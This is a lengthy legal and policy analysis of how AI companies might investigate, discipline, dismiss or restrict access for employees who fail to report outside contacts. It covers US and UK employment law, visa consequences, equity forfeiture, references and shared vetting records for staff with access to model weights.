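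She must also have a real chance to answer. In *Cotran*, the company read Cotran the accusers' statements at a meeting, explained how the investigation would proceed and interviewed five people he had suggested. He said nothing at the meeting about the affairs he later described in court, and testified that he had felt frightened and "ambushed". An employee asked without warning about a secret romance may react the same way, so a second meeting a few days later is worth the delay. Justice Mosk, who agreed with the majority, added that the employee's response must be able to influence the decision. An employer therefore gains little from holding the meeting after it has made up its mind.

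Someone other than the investigator should decide whether to dismiss the employee. At Cotran's company, a compliance manager investigated and judged it more likely than not that the harassment had occurred, and the president then reviewed her report and dismissed Cotran. In the engineer's case, the decision-maker should settle separately whether the investor was a reportable contact, whether she missed the deadline and whether she knew that her July answer was false. If the company finds that she missed the deadline but believed until August that the investor was American, a warning would be more appropriate than dismissal, and the company should check how it has treated other people who reported late.

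The company should record its findings, the evidence for them and why it chose the penalty. The dismissal letter should give the same reason that the company gives the employee's managers. In Guz v. Bechtel, Bechtel told Guz that it was cutting costs, but his layoff letter blamed a "downturn in our workload". Guz cited the difference as evidence of deceit. The court found little support for that claim, but Bechtel could have avoided the argument by giving the same explanation both times.

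### Unequal consequences

A careful investigation can make the decision fairer, but dismissal can still harm some employees far more than others. An employee on an H-1B, a temporary, employer-sponsored visa for skilled workers, may have to leave the United States after losing the job.

Under current rules, a dismissed H-1B worker generally has up to 60 days to find a new sponsor, or until their authorised stay ends if that comes sooner. The worker may stay in the US during this grace period, but it does not itself authorise them to work (Shen, *Comment on NPRM to Eliminate Post-Termination Grace Period for Certain Nonimmigrant Workers*, submitted for the US Chamber of Commerce, 2026). If a new employer files a petition in time, the worker may be able to start as soon as it is filed. The government can shorten the grace period in individual cases, though it has rarely done so (Seyfarth, *DHS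 Strikes Again*, 2026).

A worker who applies within the 60 days to change to another immigration status may also be able to stay longer, according to BAL's *USCIS lists options for laid-off nonimmigrant workers* (2024). But applying to stay as a visitor doesn't replace the lost salary, and the worker's family usually depends on the same visa.

The Department of Homeland Security has proposed abolishing the 60-day grace period for visa holders who lose their jobs. A worker's status would again depend directly on the job that justified it, according to NoticeWatch's *Eliminating the Discretionary 60-Day Grace Period* (2026). According to de Guzman's *Trump Administration Proposes Cutting Grace Period for H-1B and Other Visas* (2026), some workers would become removable as soon as they lost that job. Fragomen, an immigration law firm, lists among the affected visas the O-1, which is for people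 of extraordinary ability and is an obvious route for a leading AI researcher. The proposal has no effect until the department issues a final rule, and the comment period closed only on 10 November 2026.

Shen argues that abolition would also hurt the next employer, which might have to wait for a petition, a visa appointment and the worker's return from abroad before work could begin. The Chamber has an interest in the outcome because it represents businesses that hire these workers, but the delays are plausible. A dismissed engineer, who now has two months to look for a job, would have almost no time.

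Dismissal would harm a famous researcher with permanent residence far less. Rivals may make offers the same day, much as OpenAI announced Barret Zoph's return on the day his start-up parted ways with him. Such a person might be out of work only briefly and then earn a higher salary.

This difference will tempt companies to enforce the rule unevenly. Managers who would dismiss a junior engineer may hesitate to dismiss a star who could join a competitor, and decide that the star's unreported friendship was only an oversight. If the junior engineer is foreign and the star is not, she will have the kind of comparison that supports a discrimination claim. The company could reduce the risk by setting its normal penalties before it knows whom they will affect. It could also remove a visa holder's access but keep them employed and paid through a notice period, after taking advice on whether that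 would preserve their immigration status.

### Dismissing someone in London

Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and OpenAI and Anthropic have offices there. British employers can't rely on at-will employment. An employee with enough service can challenge a dismissal at an employment tribunal, and the employer must show that it had a fair reason and acted reasonably in dismissing for it. Misconduct can be a fair reason. Under the test from *British Home Stores v. Burchell* (1978), the tribunal asks whether the employer honestly believed in the misconduct, on reasonable grounds and after a reasonable investigation. This test is very close to the one in *Cotran*, but it applies to ordinary employees who have no special promise of job security.

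The qualifying period of service for ordinary unfair-dismissal claims will fall from two years to six months on 1 January 2027 under the Employment Rights Act 2025, according to the UK government's guidance, *Unfair dismissal rights*. Forbes Solicitors' *Employment Rights Act 2025* (2026) confirms that ministers have made the regulations that bring the change into force. The new period applies in England, Scotland and Wales, but not in Northern Ireland.

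Whether a dismissed employee can bring an ordinary unfair-dismissal claim depends on when the dismissal takes effect. Suppose an engineer joined a London office in April 2026 and failed to report a contact that autumn. She can't bring this kind of claim if her dismissal takes effect on 15 December 2026, but she can if it takes effect on 15 January 2027. Protection against discrimination and certain automatically unfair dismissals begins on the first day of employment under both the old and new rules.

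The Act also removes the limit on compensation for unfair dismissal. Faegre Drinker's *Unfair Dismissal Reform under the UK Employment Rights Act 2025* (2026) gives the current limit as 52 weeks' gross pay or £123,543, whichever is lower. Tribunals will still base awards on losses the employee can prove, and the government's *Unfair dismissal rights* states that the vast majority of awards are well below the limit. Highly paid AI researchers are among the few people for whom removing the limit could matter a great deal, but a researcher who finds an equally well-paid job within a week will have little loss to claim.

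British tribunals also consider whether dismissal was within the range of reasonable responses to what the employee did. Lying on the July form might well justify dismissal, but reporting a harmless friendship three weeks late probably would not, at least for a first lapse. A company with offices in both countries could lawfully dismiss someone in San Francisco for a lapse for which a colleague in London would get only a warning. But it would have to explain the difference if the dismissed employee alleged discrimination, and it may be simpler to apply the London standard in both places.

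## Recovering pay and equity, and suing

When an AI company dismisses an engineer for hiding a contact, she loses her salary and may lose several times as much in company shares. Most of the loss in shares is automatic under terms she accepted when the company granted them. To recover money it has already paid her, the company usually has to sue, and it can rarely claim much over an unreported contact.

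### What an employee loses on dismissal

She is entitled to all the salary she has already earned, because California's Labor Code requires an employer to pay a dismissed employee all earned wages immediately and forbids it to take back wages it has paid. The Supreme Court of California quotes both rules in *Schachter v. Citigroup, Inc.* (2009). A company that deliberately withheld her final pay until she answered questions about the investor could owe her up to 30 days' extra wages. The company must also pay her for unused holiday, which employees in California earn day by day.

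Equity is less secure. AI companies commonly grant restricted stock units, which are promises to deliver shares in stages, or options, which let the employee buy shares later at a fixed price. Employees usually earn these awards, or "vest" in them, over about four years. The company normally cancels any unvested awards on the last day of employment, whatever the reason for the dismissal.

Vested options usually last a little longer. Many plans give a former employee 90 days to exercise them, partly because one common type of option loses its favourable tax treatment three months after the job ends. Exercising options can take a lot of cash, and at a private company the employee may not be able to sell shares to raise it. Many plans cancel vested options immediately if the employee is dismissed for cause.

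Vested shares belong to the employee. The company can take them only under a lawful forfeiture or repurchase term in the plan or a shareholder agreement. If the company repurchases them at market value, the employee loses only future growth, but a repurchase at the price she paid could take away almost all of her gain.

### How the plan defines cause

Whether failing to report a contact counts as cause depends on how the equity plan defines the term. A narrow definition might cover only serious crimes, embezzlement and deliberate leaks of confidential information. The engineer who had three dinners with the investor has done none of these. Under such a plan the company could dismiss her, but she would still have 90 days to exercise her vested options.

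Broader definitions add a material breach of a written agreement or company policy, and the two sides can then argue about what is material. Her three-week delay in reporting a harmless friendship probably isn't, but her false answer in July is more likely to be. A company can avoid this argument by naming the conduct in the plan, for example "knowingly giving a false answer to a written company question about outside contacts". That wording covers concealment and leaves out people who forgot or misread the rule.

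Some agreements also give the employee a cure period, often 30 days, to fix a breach before it counts as cause. She can fix a missed report by making the report, but it is much less clear how she could fix a lie. The plan should therefore say whether the cure period applies to false answers.

Most plans let the board or one of its committees decide whether there was cause. That helps the company, but an employee is more likely to challenge the decision if the committee didn't look at the evidence. The company usually can't tighten its definition of cause for awards employees already hold without their consent, so a new definition mostly affects new grants. An engineer with grants from three different years may be subject to three definitions.

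### Taking vested equity

OpenAI's experience in 2024 shows how badly staff can react to a threat to equity they have already earned. That May, Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise it. Those who refused risked losing their vested equity. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left without signing, said he had expected this to cost him about 85% of his family's net worth.

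Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and should never have had such a provision in its documents. "Vested equity is vested equity, full stop," he wrote. OpenAI dropped the provision and told most former employees that it would not hold them to their promises to stay silent.

That dispute was about criticism of the company, and nobody had accused the employees of hiding contacts. But a clause that let a company cancel vested shares over an unreported contact would remind many employees of that dispute. They might reasonably worry that the company would use the clause against a critic who had spoken to a journalist. A narrow clause that exempts whistleblowing would reduce this worry but probably not remove it.

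OpenAI also had some control over when staff could turn their equity into cash. Because it was private, employees mostly had to wait for sales it arranged, and its documents allowed it to exclude former employees. Anthropic's stock-market listing in November 2026 weakens that kind of control over its own staff. Underwriters usually bar employees from selling for some months after a listing. Once any such restriction ends, employees can generally sell vested shares on the market, subject to insider-trading rules.

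Once an employee has sold her shares, the company can no longer cancel them and must pursue her for cash. Many private companies issue stock units that employees fully earn only when the company goes public or is bought. Going public can turn these units into ordinary shares, which puts a large part of an employee's wealth beyond the company's control. The company then controls mainly the equity that has yet to vest.

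American stock exchanges require listed companies to have a policy for clawing back incentive pay that executives received because of accounting errors. The required policy doesn't have to cover engineers or unreported contacts. Some companies, including McDonald's, BP and Kohl's, have also taken back pay from chief executives who hid relationships, but an ordinary engineer's contract seldom has terms that allow this.

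### California's limits on forfeiture and repayment

A California company can cancel unvested equity with some confidence, mainly because of *Schachter*. David Schachter, a stockbroker, chose to take 5% of his pay in restricted shares of his employer's parent company, at a 25% discount to the market price. The shares vested after two years. If he resigned or was dismissed for cause before then, he would lose both the shares and the pay he had given up for them. He resigned in March 1996 and lost 82 shares.

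Schachter argued that the company was withholding wages he had earned. The Supreme Court of California agreed that the restricted shares were wages. But it held that he had never earned full ownership because he had not stayed for two years, so the company had withheld no earned wages. The same reasoning applies to someone dismissed for cause, because the plan treated them the same way.

The court was more careful about dismissal without cause. Under the plan, an employee dismissed without cause lost the shares but got back the pay used to buy them, without interest. The court linked this to the principle that one party to a contract shouldn't prevent the other from completing it. It quoted state guidance that an employee dismissed without valid cause may be entitled to at least a proportionate share of a promised bonus. Most modern stock plans expressly provide that unvested units lapse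 on any dismissal, and courts generally start from the plan's terms. But a company takes a legal risk if it dismisses someone a week before a large grant vests and gives a flimsy reason.

The limits are stricter for money the employee has already received. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 692* (2025) bans terms in contracts made on or after 1 January 2026 that make a worker repay a debt, or pay a penalty or fee, because the job has ended. The banned penalties expressly include liquidated damages, which are sums the contract fixes in advance as compensation.

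An exception for sign-on bonuses applies only under many conditions. The repayment terms must be in a separate agreement, and the employee must have at least five business days to consult a lawyer. The amount owed must shrink in proportion to the time served, over no more than two years, and carry no interest. The employee must also be allowed to take the bonus at the end of the period instead, with no risk of repayment. If these conditions are met, the company can recover the unearned part only if she chose to leave or it dismissed her for misconduct.

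"Misconduct" here means what it does in California's unemployment insurance law, where it broadly requires a wilful and substantial breach of a duty to the employer, and ordinary carelessness isn't enough. The company could probably recover part of a bonus from an engineer who knowingly lied about the investor, but probably not from one who forgot to report him.

It is unclear whether the law also restricts the forfeiture of equity. *AB 692*, a guide by the law firm A&O Shearman, expects little difficulty with forfeiting unvested awards, because courts following *Schachter* treat them as unearned. It sees more risk in taking vested equity or in repurchase rights that take effect when the job ends. Proskauer's *New Restrictions on California's Stay-or-Pay Provisions Require Employers to Review Repayment Agreements* (2026) also treats the law's effect on equity with forfeiture or clawback terms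 as an open question. A&O Shearman's guide also warns that a court might treat an older agreement as a new one if it is amended.

An unlawful clause can be expensive even if the company never enforces it, because the law prohibits including it in the contract. Workers can claim their actual losses or $5,000 each, whichever is greater, plus legal fees. If 2,000 employees had signed, the minimum damages would be $10 million.

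A company might try to avoid the ban by tying the payment to the breach instead of to the end of the job. For example, an engineer might agree to pay $250,000 for every contact she fails to report, whether or not she is dismissed. The ban covers only terms triggered by the end of the job, so it may not cover this clause. But a court could still strike out the clause under section 1671 of California's Civil Code if the fixed sum was unreasonable when the parties agreed to it. California courts treat such a sum as a penalty if it bears no reasonable relationship to the range of harm the parties could have expected.

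Any figure would probably fail that test, because most unreported contacts do no harm, while one that led to the theft of model weights might cost the company billions. Charging the same amount for both looks like punishment. If the company collected the money from her wages, it would also face the Labor Code's ban on taking wages back.

### One engineer's losses

These figures are invented, but the terms are typical. An engineer joins a listed AI company in California in January 2027 and is dismissed 18 months later. Her salary is $400,000. She received a $120,000 sign-on bonus on terms that meet the conditions for repayment over two years. She also received 48,000 stock units and 16,000 options, all vesting in equal monthly parts over four years. The options let her buy shares at $50, and the price is now $80.

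After 18 months she has received 18,000 shares, worth $1.44 million, and can exercise 6,000 options at a gain of $180,000. She has yet to earn 30,000 units and 10,000 options. The figures in the table are before tax.

| Item | Lost if dismissed without cause | Lost if dismissed for cause |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 unvested units | $2,400,000 | $2,400,000 |
| 10,000 unvested options | $300,000 | $300,000 |
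| 6,000 vested options | Nothing, if she finds $300,000 to exercise them in time | $180,000 |
| Sign-on bonus, with 6 of 24 months left | Nothing | $30,000, if her conduct also meets the legal test of misconduct |
| 18,000 vested shares | Nothing | Nothing, unless the plan has a valid forfeiture term |
| **Total** | **$2,700,000** | **$2,910,000** |

A finding of cause adds only $210,000, or about 7% of the larger total. If the company dismisses both an engineer who reported late and one who lied, the two engineers lose almost the same amount. To treat them differently, the company has to keep the honest one employed or let some of her unvested equity vest when she leaves. A valid term that also took the vested shares would raise the loss to $4.35 million and widen the gap considerably, but it is the term most likely to end up in court.

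The totals overstate the harm to someone who can find another job quickly. Suppose a competitor hires her two months later at the same salary and grants her shares worth $3.6 million over four years. Over the 30 months in which her old awards would have vested, she loses $2.7 million in equity and receives $2.1 million in equity from the new employer. She also loses about $67,000 in salary. Her net loss is roughly $670,000 if the dismissal was without cause, and $880,000 if it was for cause. These sums are still large, but their effect on her decision to report also depends on how likely she thinks she is to be caught.

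### Disloyal employees in New York

New York gives employers a much stronger claim to past pay. Under its faithless-servant doctrine, a disloyal employee may have to return what they earned while disloyal, even if the employer can't prove it lost money.

Joseph "Chip" Skowron managed hedge funds for FrontPoint Partners, which Morgan Stanley owned. He used inside information to avoid $30 million in losses, according to Bloomberg's *Ex-Morgan Stanley Fund Manager Must Pay Back $31 Million*. A French doctor gave him the tips, and Skowron lied about them to the Securities and Exchange Commission, according to Zuckerman Spaeder's *Morgan Stanley Socks “Faithless Servant” With $31 Million Judgment*. He pleaded guilty in 2011 and received a five-year sentence.

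The criminal court ordered Skowron to repay a fifth of his earnings from the period of the conspiracy, and Morgan Stanley sued for the rest. In *Morgan Stanley v. Skowron* (2013), Judge Shira Scheindlin of the US District Court for the Southern District of New York ruled for the bank. Skowron had to give up all his pay from his first disloyal act onwards, about $31 million in total, according to Orrick's *Payback Time* (2014). That included ordinary salary, which California's wage law firmly protects.

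Concealment was part of the case against Skowron. IBTimes UK's *'Faithless' Ex-Morgan Stanley Fund Manager Ordered to Repay $31m to Former Employer* reports that the judge noted he had lied to investigators and had not told his employer what he was doing. Morgan Stanley had made its code of conduct a condition of his employment, and the code required employees to report their own violations, according to Midpage's case summary *Stanley v. Skowron*. But Skowron was hiding a crime he committed on the job, so the ruling doesn't show that a court would take years of pay from someone who hid a friendship.

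Pospis Law describes two tests that New York courts use for disloyalty. Skowron failed even the stricter one, which requires that the misconduct run through the employee's whole service. An employee who "omits to disclose any interest which would naturally influence his conduct" can fail the looser one. The looser test is about as close as American law comes to making someone repay money for not reporting. A researcher in New York who secretly took consulting fees from a foreign laboratory would fit the quoted description well, but one who hid a romance would fit it less well unless there were signs that the romance had affected her work.

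A company can't easily apply the doctrine to employees in San Francisco by choosing New York law in their contracts. Under section 925 of California's Labor Code, an employee who lives and works mainly in California can usually cancel such a clause if she had to accept it to get the job, unless her own lawyer helped negotiate it. Companies can therefore bring the strongest claim mainly against staff in their New York offices. A New York law signed in December 2025, which Proskauer calls the "Trapped at Work Act", moved the state closer to California on repayment agreements.

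### Suing over the silence itself

A trade-secret claim requires misappropriation, which means that somebody wrongly acquired, disclosed or used the secret. A company that fears losing its secrets therefore can't win such a claim just by showing that an engineer failed to report the investor. If the two talked only about the engineer's debts, there was no misappropriation, however suspicious their dinners look.

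The case of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, illustrates the difference. When prosecutors first charged him in 2024, they alleged that he had been secretly working for two technology companies based in China, according to the US Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*. An employer would want to know about those jobs, but all four counts in the indictment were for stealing trade secrets. The jobs helped explain why he might have taken files, but prosecutors could not have brought those charges over the jobs alone.

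A claim for breach of contract fits non-reporting better, because the engineer promised in writing to report certain contacts and didn't. Damages are harder to prove, because they compensate for a loss, and in California the loss must be clearly ascertainable in its nature and origin. The company would have to show what it would have done with a timely report and how much better off it would now be. If the investor learned nothing, the company would probably be no better off, and the court may award only a token sum.

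The company could claim the cost of its investigation. But it would have investigated the investor even if she had reported him on time, so it could recover at most the extra cost of finding out late. A few weeks of an investigator's time might cost tens of thousands of dollars, which is less than the lawsuit would cost.

Her false answer in July might also support a claim for fraud. The company could say that it relied on the answer when it kept her on and let her shares keep vesting. But she worked throughout those months, and she would reply that the company received the work it paid for. The company's argument would be stronger if it could show that it would have removed her from a sensitive project straight away if she had answered truthfully, and that something then went wrong on that project.

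Besides incurring legal fees, a company that sues could have to reveal how it handles security. The engineer's lawyers could demand documents showing how the company treated other employees who failed to report, which is the evidence she would need for a discrimination claim. They could also question the security team about how it monitors staff. A company trying to protect secrets from foreign intelligence services may not want to disclose this, even in private arbitration. Lawsuits make more sense once there is evidence of theft, and by then the unreported contact is a minor part of the case.

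### What criminal law reaches

Before 2010, a federal fraud law might have covered some hidden conflicts of interest. The law makes it a crime to use fraud to deprive someone of "the intangible right of honest services", and prosecutors used it against employees who secretly put their own interests ahead of their employer's. In *Skilling v. United States* (2010), a case about the former chief executive of Enron, the U.S. Supreme Court limited the offence to bribes and kickbacks. The government had asked the court to include undisclosed self-dealing by private employees, but the court refused because the law would then be too vague.

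After *Skilling*, an engineer doesn't commit honest-services fraud by hiding a friendship with an investor or a financial stake in the investor's firm. If the investor pays her to steer a contract his way, she may well commit it, but the offence is then taking the bribe.

Other laws apply when an employee works for a foreign government. In *United States v. Ahmad Abouammo*, the US Department of Justice charged a former Twitter employee with acting as an agent of Saudi Arabia without notifying the US Attorney General. Prosecutors alleged that he and a colleague had given Saudi officials private information about Twitter users, including dissidents. They also charged him with giving the FBI false documents about payments he had received from a Saudi official. None of these charges was for keeping the relationship from Twitter.

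The case against Abdulrahman Alfozan, the former OpenAI engineer, shows the same gap at an AI company. He joined OpenAI in July 2025. According to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), staff found an audio recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room on about 30 September 2026. It was wrapped in toilet paper and its contents were encrypted. OpenAI concluded that somebody had installed it about two days earlier. Security cameras had recorded Alfozan near the room on several dates, although he was not authorized to enter it.

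Police arrested him on 9 October, and OpenAI dismissed him the same day, according to *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), in which the Chinese news site 凤凰网 recounts a Wall Street Journal report. He faces one charge of intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison and a $250,000 fine. He pleaded not guilty on 6 November.

Prosecutors also say that Alfozan was often in touch with a member of the Saudi royal family over WhatsApp throughout 2025 and 2026. The royal was allegedly recruiting him for a job on a planned AI initiative in Saudi Arabia, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Ordered Held Pending Trial* (2026), which relays a WIRED report. In May 2026 the royal allegedly wrote that Saudi Arabia needed him more than the United States did. Alfozan replied "100", which prosecutors read as agreement.

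Prosecutors used these messages to argue that he might flee, as Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026) reports, and the judge ordered him held without bail. He was later released on a $1 million bond. On 25 November, prosecutors asked the court to revoke his release, again citing his communications with Saudi officials, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*. They have not charged him for the contact or for keeping it from OpenAI.

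If the allegations are accurate, a report in May would have reached OpenAI about four months before somebody hid the recorder. But nobody has established that the messages had anything to do with the recording, and an employee considering a job elsewhere has an ordinary reason not to tell his employer. A rule that covers such approaches should make clear that the company wants to know who is asking and won't punish the employee for listening to an offer.

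The charges could still change. Prosecutors say they are still investigating what he meant to do with hundreds of audio files on his computer, IANS reports. His lawyer says prosecutors have acknowledged finding no new evidence that he stole trade secrets or acted as an unregistered Saudi agent. If they later brought either charge, they would have to prove that he took secrets or acted for Saudi Arabia, not just that he hid the messages from OpenAI.

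## Removing access, and penalties that follow a person to the next employer

A company that suspects the engineer of hiding her dinners with the investor can protect its models by switching off her access to the weights the same afternoon, without proving anything. It can leave her job, salary and shares alone. Access authorisation, like a security clearance, rests on a prediction about whether a person will keep secrets, and the company can revise that prediction when it learns new facts.

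### Granting and suspending access

A sensible access system starts with how much harm each person could do. Khawam and Schnabel, writing for Just Security in July 2026, propose three levels of vetting for staff at AI companies. Most employees would need only a basic check of their status and a search of official screening lists. People who query unreleased models or run tests involving weapons or cyberattacks would get a closer review of their foreign contacts. The few who could move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards would get the strictest vetting.

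The middle test comes from US arms-export rules, under which some organisations screen employees for "substantive contacts" with certain countries. These include regular travel there, continuing contact with the country's agents or nationals, and business ties. A contact-reporting rule covers many of the same contacts. If an employee left one out, the company granted her access on incomplete information, so it can reconsider that access without first establishing whether she lied.

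The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues also limits what one person can do with access. It requires two people to approve critical operations on protected models, partly because private vetting has limits. For operations on weights, at least one of the two must be a custodian, someone at the highest of the draft's five levels. Only custodians may enter the secure rooms without an escort, and even they may not enter alone.

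A company that follows these rules will depend heavily on its custodians. If it has only three, suspending one could hold up a training run, and managers will look for reasons not to do it. One or two trained substitutes would probably be enough to prevent this. Appointing many more would widen access, and *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that RAND's 2024 report on securing model weights made it a priority to reduce the number of people with access.

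A suspension also has to cut off all of the engineer's access, including her password, her badge, the files on her laptop, shared accounts and any AI agents running under her credentials.

### Notice and review

An at-will employer can generally suspend an employee's access without a hearing. It still has good reason to offer a review soon afterwards, because the first report may be wrong or the employee may have an explanation.

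Federal agencies often separate the emergency decision to suspend someone's access from the more careful decision that follows. In the Air Force's special access programmes, which protect especially sensitive projects, a person must be eligible and then also get access to the particular project. A programme security officer can temporarily suspend that access in an emergency but must then take the case to a more senior security director, according to Mondaq. A separate board hears appeals.

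Energy Department rules (published on eCFR) set deadlines for settling doubts about someone's access. A manager has 10 calendar days to decide, and a director then normally has 30 days to choose a course, such as granting access or opening a formal review. A Nuclear Regulatory Commission rule (reprinted by CustomsMobile) requires an employer that ends someone's access to tell them why, and that they may be eligible again if they return to work that requires access.

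A company could borrow from all three. Suppose the colleague mentions the dinners on Monday 14 September. The security lead suspends the engineer's access that afternoon. By Wednesday the engineer has written notice that the company is looking into an outside contact she may not have reported, and that her pay and vesting continue. The notice doesn't name the colleague.

The employee gives her side within a week. By 28 September, a senior manager outside the security team decides whether to restore all or part of her access or withdraw it until a fixed review date. She can appeal to someone who had no part in the decision.

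### Why withdrawal is easier to undo than dismissal

If the company clears the engineer on 28 September, she has lost two weeks on her project. If it had dismissed her on 14 September instead, it would have to offer her the job back, restore her cancelled shares and hope she hadn't accepted another offer. If she were on an H-1B visa, she would also have used two weeks of her 60-day grace period.

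A mistaken suspension of access does much less damage than a mistaken dismissal, so the company can reasonably act on weaker evidence. A colleague's remark is a fair basis for suspending someone's access to the model weights for two weeks, but a poor one for dismissing her. Suspending her access also doesn't require the company to decide whether her conduct meets the equity plan's definition of cause.

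Suspending access still carries legal risk. In *Muldrow v. City of St. Louis* (2024), a police sergeant alleged that her department had moved her out of its intelligence division because she was a woman. Her rank and pay stayed the same, but she lost her FBI status, an unmarked car and a regular schedule. The U.S. Supreme Court held that she had to show some harm from the transfer, but not significant harm. An engineer who loses access to the models she works on could make a similar argument if her colleague kept access. A safety researcher who loses access after speaking to a regulator could allege retaliation.

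The longer a suspension of access lasts, the more it resembles a dismissal. A researcher who can't use the company's models may have little to do, and colleagues will guess why. After months of this, she may resign and argue that the company forced her out. A company that has decided never to restore her access should either move her to a real job that doesn't need it or end her employment openly.

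### What a former employer can tell the next one

A suspended employee can also resign and join a competitor, taking with her what she remembers of her old company's methods. Unlike the loss of a clearance, the suspension won't appear in a government database, so the new company will see only what she puts on her CV unless it asks her old employer.

California law protects a former employer that answers a prospective employer's questions about someone's performance or qualifications, if it relies on credible evidence and acts without malice. Truth is also a defence to defamation. The company could therefore say fairly safely that the engineer answered "no" to a written question about outside contacts and later confirmed three dinners with an investor. Calling her a security threat would be much riskier, because the company can't prove she is one.

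The company should also wait for a new employer to ask before saying why someone left. California's Labor Code makes it a crime to keep a former employee out of a job by misrepresentation, and lets the employee sue for triple damages. The code permits a truthful statement of why someone left if the new employer requests it, but treats an unrequested statement as initial evidence of a violation. A security chief who calls a rival to warn it about the engineer could therefore create legal risk for the company even if everything he says is true.

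Overly favorable references carry a smaller risk. In *Randi W. v. Muroc Joint Unified School District* (1997), the California Supreme Court allowed a pupil to sue school districts that had warmly recommended an administrator without mentioning complaints of sexual misconduct. She alleged that he later molested her at his new school. The ruling concerns foreseeable physical injury, so it probably doesn't extend to stolen trade secrets. Many employers avoid both problems by confirming only job titles and dates.

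The hiring company can get around some of this reticence by asking the candidate. It could ask on its application form whether an employer has ever withdrawn her access to sensitive systems over an unreported contact, and have her authorise former employers to answer the same question. If she lies and the company finds out, it can dismiss her. But it may never find out if her old employer will confirm only her dates of employment.

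### Sharing information between labs

On 6 April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Alphabet announced that they would share information about Chinese-linked industrial espionage through the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit they had founded with Microsoft. They plan to detect and publicly report attempts to steal their technology, according to *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026) by FDD, a Washington research institute. The paper focuses on distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The Forum could in principle also share warnings about individual employees, but that would be legally much harder.

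Antitrust law is one obstacle. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that sharing cybersecurity information was unlikely to violate antitrust law, but they made an exception for information that reveals important business details or affects prices. FDD reports that this exception has made AI companies cautious about sharing information even on distillation. If competing labs circulated the names of people who hid their contacts, and all declined to hire them, a court might treat this as an agreement not to hire.

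In 2010 the Justice Department took action against Google, Apple and four other companies over promises not to approach one another's staff. Google, Apple, Intel and Adobe later paid $415 million to settle a related employee lawsuit. Labs that exchange names should at least make their hiring decisions independently.

Privacy law would also restrict a shared list. A California employer that uses an outside body's investigative report on a candidate must disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry, get written permission and let the candidate request a copy. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that these requirements can prevent foreign-influence checks. According to Just Security, he argued that a candidate shouldn't see a counterintelligence assessment. That concern is fair, but the copy may be the candidate's only chance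 to discover that the investigator has confused her with someone of the same name.

Labs can more safely share information about the people who approach their employees. If two companies learn that the same investor keeps inviting engineers to dinner, each can warn its staff without finding out who went. The companies should still describe only what he did, because he may be a genuine investor and he can sue for defamation too.

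The government has proposed a centre, led by the Department of Homeland Security, for sharing information about threats to AI. In February 2026 an official at the department's cybersecurity agency said there was no timeline for setting it up, according to FDD.

### Records that employers must keep

When a registered broker leaves a U.S. securities firm, the firm must file Form U5 with FINRA, the industry's self-regulatory body, within 30 days and state why the broker left. Other firms can check the form before they hire the broker, and some of the information appears on BrokerCheck, a free public website.

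Employers that must explain dismissals will want protection from defamation claims. In *Rosenberg v. MetLife* (2007), MetLife had written on a dismissed representative's form that he was possibly an accessory to money laundering. New York's highest court held that employers have an absolute privilege for statements on the form, so employees can't sue for defamation even if a statement is malicious. Many other states protect only statements made without malice. New York's rule encourages employers to be frank, but it leaves employees little chance of compensation for a false entry.

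A public record also doesn't keep people out of the industry. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2016) used BrokerCheck data on about 1.2 million financial advisers registered between 2005 and 2015. It counted six kinds of disclosure as misconduct, including regulatory offences and customer disputes resolved in the customer's favour.

Almost half of the advisers with misconduct in a given year had left their firm by the next year. Some would have left anyway, since 19% of other advisers did. Of those who lost their jobs after misconduct, 44% found work in the industry within a year. So out of 100 advisers with misconduct, about 50 keep their jobs, about 22 find new ones in the industry within a year, and about 28 are still out of the industry after a year.

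Advisers with misconduct records were more likely to leave the industry than comparable colleagues, and those who found new jobs moved to less desirable, lower-paying firms. But those firms employed more people with misconduct records and were less likely to dismiss anyone for new misconduct. Egan and colleagues suggest that these firms survive because unsophisticated customers don't know the records exist or don't know how to read them.

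AI companies may behave differently from brokerages. A lab has a stronger reason to check whom it hires, because someone who hid contacts puts the lab's own secrets at risk, while a dishonest adviser puts the money of a brokerage's customers at risk. But very few people can do the most advanced work, so a start-up trying to catch up may care more about what a researcher knows than about why a competitor dismissed her.

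The nuclear industry offers a closer parallel, because its shared records concern access. Private operators decide who may enter protected parts of a plant without an escort. Under the federal rule on eCFR, they must warn applicants in writing that refusing a background check or falsifying information is sufficient cause to deny or end access. If an applicant withdraws consent during the check, the operator must record the reason given and share it with other operators, along with any relevant findings, so an applicant who expects to fail can't withdraw and apply to another plant with a clean record.

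AI companies could use a similar shared record for access to the weights of advanced models, but it would need legal backing to reduce the antitrust and privacy problems. The law should limit entries to serious findings, such as a knowingly false answer, and give the employee a copy and a right to challenge it. Without those limits, a company could use one entry to shut a critic out of every leading lab.

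### The case for government-backed vetting

The government could avoid some of these problems by vetting people itself. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June, President Trump told defence, energy and intelligence officials to develop partnerships with "willing" AI companies within 120 days, a deadline that passed on 3 October. The partnerships "may include" help with personnel vetting, so agencies don't have to offer it, and companies can decline. The memorandum contains no penalty for employees who hide a contact.

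Government investigators have information that no company can buy, including intelligence on which investors and recruiters work for foreign services. Gekker and colleagues note that ordinary commercial checks cover little more than criminal records and past employment. These checks can't identify contacts with foreign intelligence or financial problems that would make someone easy to blackmail. False statements in a government investigation can also have legal consequences beyond losing a job, which would fill one of the main gaps in a company's own questionnaire.

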